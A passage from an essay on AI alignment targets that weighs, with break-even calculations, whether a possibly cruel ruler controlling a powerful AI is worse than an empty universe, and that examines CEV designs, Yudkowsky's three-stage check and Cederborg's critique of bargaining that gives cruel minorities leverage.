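The same calculation can take the chance of cruelty as given and find how bad a cruel future would have to be for an empty universe to be better. Habryka guesses a 3 per cent chance that his ruler has a real taste for torture. At that chance, the ruler is better than an empty universe unless *k* is more than about 32. A commenter's guess for rulers in general is 10 per cent, which lowers the threshold to 9. Two people who both accept 3 per cent will therefore disagree about the ruler if one thinks *k* is 10 and the other thinks it is 100.

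Some futures are neither good nor cruel. A selfish ruler who stored nearly everything to prolong his own life would produce a future worth about zero. Suppose a ruler has a 60 per cent chance of producing a good future, a 37 per cent chance of one worth about zero and a 3 per cent chance of a cruel one. His rule is worse in expectation than an empty universe once *k* is above 20, rather than 32, because a good future is less likely.

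A ruler can also make the future worse than one with nobody in it by devoting only a small share of his resources to cruelty. Suppose he spends 99 per cent on making people happy and 1 per cent on tormenting others, and a unit spent on torment does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good. The total is then 0.99 − 1, which is slightly below zero. Revenge on existing enemies would use far less than 1 per cent of his resources, but cruelty that grows with his resources could reach that share.

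### What the ruler is compared with

If the alternative to the ruler is worth *v* instead of zero, the ruler is the better choice only if the chance of cruelty is below (1 − *v*)/(1 + *k*). For an AI that made only paperclips, *v* would be about zero. An AI that had absorbed some human decency might produce a future half as good as the ruler's good one, and a wider group of people might produce one 90 per cent as good. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of cruelty in each case.

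| *k* | Against an empty universe | Against an AI's future worth 0.5 | Against a group's future worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

The alternative, a future run by AI, could also be worse than nothing. Habryka accepts that some such futures could contain a great deal of suffering, though he thinks this much less likely than the scenario he and a critic were discussing. If an AI's future were worth −1 on average, a ruler would be preferable at *k* = 100 if his chance of being cruel were below about 2 per cent.

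Governments are more likely to face a choice between two risks. Suppose a country can keep a rival ruler from controlling a powerful AI by building one faster, but hurrying adds a risk *r* that the AI escapes human control and leaves the universe empty. Otherwise the future is good. Hurrying is then worth 1 − *r*, and letting the ruler have the AI is worth 1 − *p*(1 + *k*), so hurrying is better only if *r* is below *p*(1 + *k*). With a 3 per cent chance of cruelty, someone who thinks *k* is 1 should accept at most a 6 per cent risk of escape, and someone who thinks it is 10 should accept up to 33 per cent. If *k* is 100, even certain extinction would be better than letting the ruler have the AI.

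Thane Ruthenis rated this ruler's control of a powerful AI as worse than extinction, but he could have done so without thinking the ruler likely to be cruel. If someone thinks a cruel future would be 33 times as bad as a good one would be good, a 3 per cent chance of cruelty is enough to justify that rating. This calculation also assumes that the ruler would never lose control of his AI, which favours him.

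### Whether happiness can make up for torture

One commenter told Habryka that torturing someone for eternity is far worse than having no future at all. Habryka replied that one victim must cancel out some number of people with happy lives, and that the question is how many.

If the ruler torments only his existing enemies, it makes little difference to the total even if each victim's suffering cancels the happiness of a billion people. 10,000 victims would then cancel the happiness of ten trillion people, which is only one ten-millionth of the population if a billion people live around each of a hundred billion stars. But if the ruler creates victims until they make up one person in a thousand, the future is worse than an empty one if each victim's suffering cancels the happiness of more than 999 people.

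The commenter didn't accept that such a number exists for a paradise full of newly created people, but was less sure about a paradise for people already alive, because their goals matter in a way that those of merely possible people do not. If humanity as a whole chose to run the risk, with nobody knowing who the victims would be, the commenter would accept that, especially if people could opt out. Under a lone ruler, people could make that choice or opt out only if he let them.

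Another commenter had concluded, after long thought, that preventing eternal torture matters more than creating any amount of good. Habryka called this a "very confused moral position" and asked the commenter to imagine an almost perfect life that includes a tenth of a second of torture once every 10,000 years. Nearly anyone would want that life. The torture takes up about one part in three trillion of it, and Habryka thought the real proportion of suffering would probably be smaller still. It would be smaller in a galaxy with 10,000 victims, whose share of the population corresponds to a tenth of a second every 30 million years or so.

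The commenter answered that the example works only if three assumptions are true. The first is that long torture differs from a tenth of a second of torture only in length. But a tenth of a second is over before anyone can dread it. Someone in the tenth year of torture remembers the previous nine and expects more, and may no longer be able to think about anything else.

The second assumption is that good is separable across time, a term the commenter took from the philosopher John Broome. It means that what happens at one moment adds the same amount to the total whatever happens at other moments. Over a trillion years, a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years adds up to about 116 days. A person could accept those instants scattered through a happy life and still refuse 116 straight days of torture.

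The third is that good is separable across people, so it doesn't matter whether the suffering and the happiness go to the same person. In Habryka's example, one person gets both and can decide that the life is worth it. The ruler's victim gets only the torture, while other people get the happy years.

*biting philosophical bullet* (2022), a blog post, makes a similar objection. It responds to a puzzle that compares a world of 10¹⁸ flourishing people with a world where 10¹⁸ people suffer horribly and a larger number have lives that are worth living but not good. Anyone who adds up welfare has to prefer the second world once the number of mediocre lives is large enough. The blogger thinks no number is large enough, because only individuals suffer and nobody experiences all the suffering in the universe. The blogger accepts the awkward consequence that a world with more happy people is no better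 than one with fewer.

This objection may prove too much, because if nothing adds up across people, a ruler who tortures a billion billion people does nothing worse than one who tortures a single person. Hardly anyone who fears a cruel ruler believes that. Someone could count victims and still deny that other people's happiness makes up for their suffering, perhaps because each victim has a complaint that remains however happy others are. But that is a claim about what people owe one another, and it doesn't follow from the fact that only individuals feel pain.

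A more precise version is lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, a view that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines and Rhys Southan explains in *Summary: The weight of suffering*. On this view, some level of suffering over a lifetime is so bad that no amount of well-being can counterbalance it. In the break-even sum, *k* becomes infinite for any future that contains such a life, so any chance of cruelty above zero is too large.

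The threshold is hard to defend wherever it lies, because enough happiness could make up for a life of suffering just above it, but no amount could make up for a very slightly worse one. A tiny increase in one person's pain would matter more than the happiness of a galaxy. The view also gives no special reason to fear a bad ruler. As Habryka pointed out, almost any future under human control looks bad to someone who counts only suffering, because almost any will contain some. Such a person would have to prefer whichever option led to the fewest ruined lives, and there might be more of them under a kind ruler who settled a galaxy than under a cruel one who stayed on Earth.

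The commenter admitted that this position has strange consequences, but thought that Habryka's did too, and the puzzle about the two worlds supports that. The position doesn't seem "confused", since it rests on rejecting assumptions philosophers have long disputed. Still, Habryka's example shows that few people treat even extreme pain as infinitely bad within a single life. Anyone who treats it as infinitely bad when one person suffers and others benefit is relying heavily on their being different people.

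Even people who accept a finite *k* have no good way to estimate it. One could ask how many years of the happiest possible life would make up for a year of the worst torture, but nobody has experienced either. Minds that a ruler designed might also feel much stronger joy or pain than humans can.

Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't give a clear answer. Suppose that *k* is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000. If a good future is worth 1 in both cases, *k* averages about 500, and the chance of cruelty has to be below 0.2 per cent for the ruler to be acceptable. If the cruel future is instead fixed at −1 in both cases, the good future is worth either 1 or 0.001, which averages about 0.5, and the ruler is acceptable up to a 33 per cent chance of cruelty. The two calculations use the same beliefs and differ only in which outcome's value is held fixed, and there is no agreed reason to choose one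 over the other.

### From one cruel ruler to a cruel minority

If 3 per cent of people would want torture after reflection, a person chosen at random has a 3 per cent chance of being one of them. A group of eight billion people would almost certainly contain about 240 million such people. Whether the group is safer depends on how it turns people's wishes into a decision.

Sharing out the universe equally would have the same average value as giving it all to a randomly chosen ruler. If everyone did as they liked with their own share, 97 per cent of the universe would be good and 3 per cent cruel, for a total of 0.97 − 0.03*k*. Equal shares would rule out a universal hell but guarantee that part of the universe is one.

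Majority voting does much better if most people oppose cruelty, even in a small council. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of being cruel and *k* is 100. A single ruler is worth −9.1 on average. With three members, the chance that at least two are cruel is 2.8 per cent, and the council is worth about −1.8. With five members, the chance of a cruel majority falls below 1 per cent, and the council is worth slightly more than an empty universe.

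These figures are correct only if each member's chance of being cruel is independent of the others'. Members of the same ruling party may have risen by the same methods and share the same enemies. If they would either all be cruel or all be kind, a council of five would be no safer than one of them alone.

In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky wanted CEV to weigh how strongly and clearly people wish for something, as well as how many do. A weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent. If the 10 per cent care ten times as much, for example, their wish has a total strength of 100 against 60. He also thought it should be easier to block a plan than to get one adopted, and easiest of all to rule out a narrow range of futures. A few people who could not bear the thought of torture could then prevent it, even if nearly everyone else would tolerate it.

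But he changed his mind about these rules before he finished the paper. He worried they would make it too hard for people to agree on replacing the programmers' first attempt with something better. He decided they belonged to a pleasant society that people might choose later, and that the AI might not start with them. He therefore hoped a minority that cares strongly would be protected, but did not make that protection a fixed part of the design.

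### When most people would allow it

A minority can't block cruelty if the majority wants what it gets from the cruelty. When Yudkowsky worried that only 20 per cent of people might be nice, he was partly thinking of people who would let others torture innocent minds because they themselves lost nothing by it. He also saw that the other 80 per cent might vote to rewrite the system so that only their own wishes counted, or to make sure the nice minority grew up to be as selfish as they were.

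A reader was uneasy that the design left this possible. Yudkowsky attributed this unease to a belief in inalienable rights, and answered that the AI could learn of such rights only from the people who believe in them. He argued that writing them in would amount to taking over the world if most people, on reflection, didn't believe in them. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would adopt its own bill of rights soon after the AI started, but that guess depends on most people being nice.

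He was willing to consider a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But the judge might reject a good future for being unfamiliar. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be horrified by marriages between black and white people. Arbital adds that ancient Greeks might have been dismayed by a future in which nobody died gloriously in battle.

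Arbital also describes a harder version of the worry, the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90 per cent of people would, on reflection, want to own artificial people as slaves and be free to hurt them, and would enjoy being emperors so much that even the strongest objections of the other 10 per cent wouldn't outweigh their wishes. The usual reasons for including everyone then lose their force for the people who build the AI. Fairness would have to include fairness to the slaves, and the builders couldn't defer to the majority's better judgement if they would still reject that judgement after reflection.

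Yudkowsky's answer on Arbital is a check in three stages, with two votes and a fallback:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as if nobody would check the result. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes that worry, so that people don't shape their wishes to get past it.
2. The AI separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They can approve or reject everyone's combined wishes but can't edit them. They have to decide whether the result is too horrible to allow, and the AI removes any thought that they might get something better by rejecting it. If they approve, the AI carries out everyone's wishes.
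3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this version too. If they reject it as well, the AI shuts down safely and the builders think again.

Yudkowsky meant the fallback to have some poetic justice. Someone who thinks it's fine to ignore others when he has the power can hardly complain when those in power ignore that part of him. The fallback removes only the parts of him that would behave this way, so his other wishes still count.

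A check that caught nine out of ten cruel futures and replaced them with nothing would raise the highest acceptable chance of cruelty at *k* = 100 from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent. A ruler in sole control has no such check unless the people who built his AI included one.

But the check relies on the contributors being better than everyone else, and there is little reason to expect this if 90 per cent of humanity is selfish. Weighting them by contribution also gives the most influence to whoever paid the most, so if one rich man paid for nearly all of the project, the group's future would depend on whether his extrapolated volition could allow slavery. The fallback is also better at removing selfishness than righteousness. A man who would consult his neighbours and care for most of them, but who sincerely believed that traitors deserve endless pain, might keep that belief through the whole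 procedure.

### Bargaining with people who want a hell

Later versions of CEV let people bargain, to try to protect minorities. Arbital borrows a "parliamentary model" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who devised it for someone unsure which moral theory is true. In CEV, each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated wishes. The delegate can give way on matters the person hardly cares about in return for support on those they care about most.

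The delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each proposal's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The AI never holds the lottery and instead adopts the proposal with the most votes. But because the delegates have to act as if even a single vote might decide the outcome, every minority has some bargaining power. Without this rule, 51 per cent of people could do whatever they liked to the other 49 per cent.

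Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, pointed out that cruel people get this leverage too. A reviewer of his post thought a simple example would be enough to show the problem. Suppose four of five people want cake, which is worth 1 to each of them, and the fifth wants to spank the other four, which is worth −5 to each of them. If a lottery chose one of the five to decide, the expected value for each of the four would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. They would be better off with neither cake nor a spanking, which is worth 0, so their delegates would vote to give the fifth person all the cake if he gave up the spanking. He would agree if he preferred all the cake to a one-in-five chance of spanking them.

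The same thing can happen with the whole future. Suppose that 1 per cent of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. In a lottery, each of the other 99 per cent could expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. In exchange for not building the hell, the 1 per cent could therefore demand that the AI use every star as they wished, and the other delegates would have reason to accept.

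This is the same break-even calculation, with the cruel share of the population replacing the ruler's chance of cruelty. Bargaining from an imaginary lottery can leave the majority with only the expected value of a ruler chosen at random. In one way the bargain is worse, because a random ruler would still give them heaven 99 times out of 100, whereas the bargain could guarantee that they get nothing.

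The majority might not have to give up so much. If the 1 per cent wanted stars nearly as much as they wanted a hell, both sides could gain from a deal somewhere in between. But the majority would give up more to avoid a worse hell. If the hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth about −9 to each member of the majority, and their delegates would accept a future far worse than an empty universe to avoid it.

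In Cederborg's own example, a tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. The fanatics would trade a small chance of this for a near certainty of some lesser punishment, and the heretics' delegates would agree, to avoid the small chance of the worst. Nearly everyone would then vote for a punishment that almost nobody wants. This lesser punishment could still be dreadful, because the bargain only requires that the AI can think of something far worse.

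The heretics vastly outnumber the fanatics and would win any real vote, but this doesn't help them, because their delegates aren't allowed to count on winning. They also can't treat the threat as a bluff, because the delegates represent what people would want on reflection, and the fanatics would want to carry it out even if it gained them nothing.

In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably notice such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to build CEV. He added that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway, even with a long time to think.

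He gave up that starting point but not the idea of combining people's wishes, and other rules for combining them give cruel people less power. Under a majority vote, 1 per cent of people can't extract anything, but the 80 or 90 per cent who would tolerate slavery can get their way. If everyone had to agree, a single person who hated other people's happiness could block every good future. Yudkowsky's 2004 rule may come closest to helping with both problems. It makes a narrow range of futures easy to block, so a few people could rule out torture, but a few sadists would find it much harder to block happiness because they would have to rule out nearly every future that anyone else wants.

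### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg thinks the problem is more fundamental than the lottery. In his example, an AI does what billions of people want. Some of their wishes are about Steve, an ordinary person whose single vote gives him no real influence over which of those wishes the AI adopts. In a later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), he argues that this problem is inherent in any AI that does what a group wants, whatever rule it uses to combine people's wishes.

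Cederborg's remedy is to give each person a say over wishes that concern them. The AI would take a wish about Steve into account only if the wish showed concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. Everyone else in the group would have the same protection. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve meets neither condition, so the AI would ignore it. Their delegates would then have nothing to threaten him with, and his delegate would have no reason to accept a lesser punishment. Cederborg presents this as a large family of designs and concedes that it would not appeal to someone who hates all humans and wants them to suffer.

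The remedy works well in the example it was designed for. But Cederborg's claim about every group is harder to accept, because Steve could lack control over what others want for him and still be safe if nearly all of them wished him well. His danger depends on how many people want to hurt him and how much power the rule gives them. Having a say would protect him even if his neighbours turned out worse than he had hoped.

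The condition about well-being could let the AI count many wishes that Steve would hate. A ruler might want to confiscate a composer's paper because he thinks a calm life would be better for her. Since he is concerned for her well-being, the AI would count his wish without asking her. Requiring the affected person's approval in every case would prevent this, but it would also stop the AI from counting a mother's wish that her son give up heroin if he didn't want to.

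Many wishes also concern more than one person. Bob's wish that Steve not kill him is about Steve as well as Bob, but Steve might not approve of it, and it has nothing to do with Steve's well-being. A sensible version of the rule would surely protect Bob, but someone would have to decide whom each wish is really about, and people would disagree in harder cases.

Cederborg's rule leaves a more serious gap for people who don't exist yet, because it protects only the people whose wishes the AI combines. A sadist's wish to create a trillion new victims isn't about Steve or anyone else now alive, so the rule gives no one in the group a special say over it. Other people could still oppose the plan, but they would have to rely on their numbers or on how much they cared. Extending the rule to everyone the AI might create would close the gap, much as Moret wants digital minds' own wishes to count as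 soon as they exist. The builders would then have to decide which possible minds can suffer, and what a mind that doesn't exist yet would approve of.

The same rule could limit a single ruler. His AI could refuse to act on any wish about another person unless the wish showed concern for that person or the person would approve. Most of his subjects would then be safe from his hatred even if it survived reflection, though not from his ideas about what was good for them. But his extrapolated volition alone would no longer decide everything. The builders would also have to add the limit before he controlled the AI, because a ruler who wanted to hurt people would have a strong reason to remove it.
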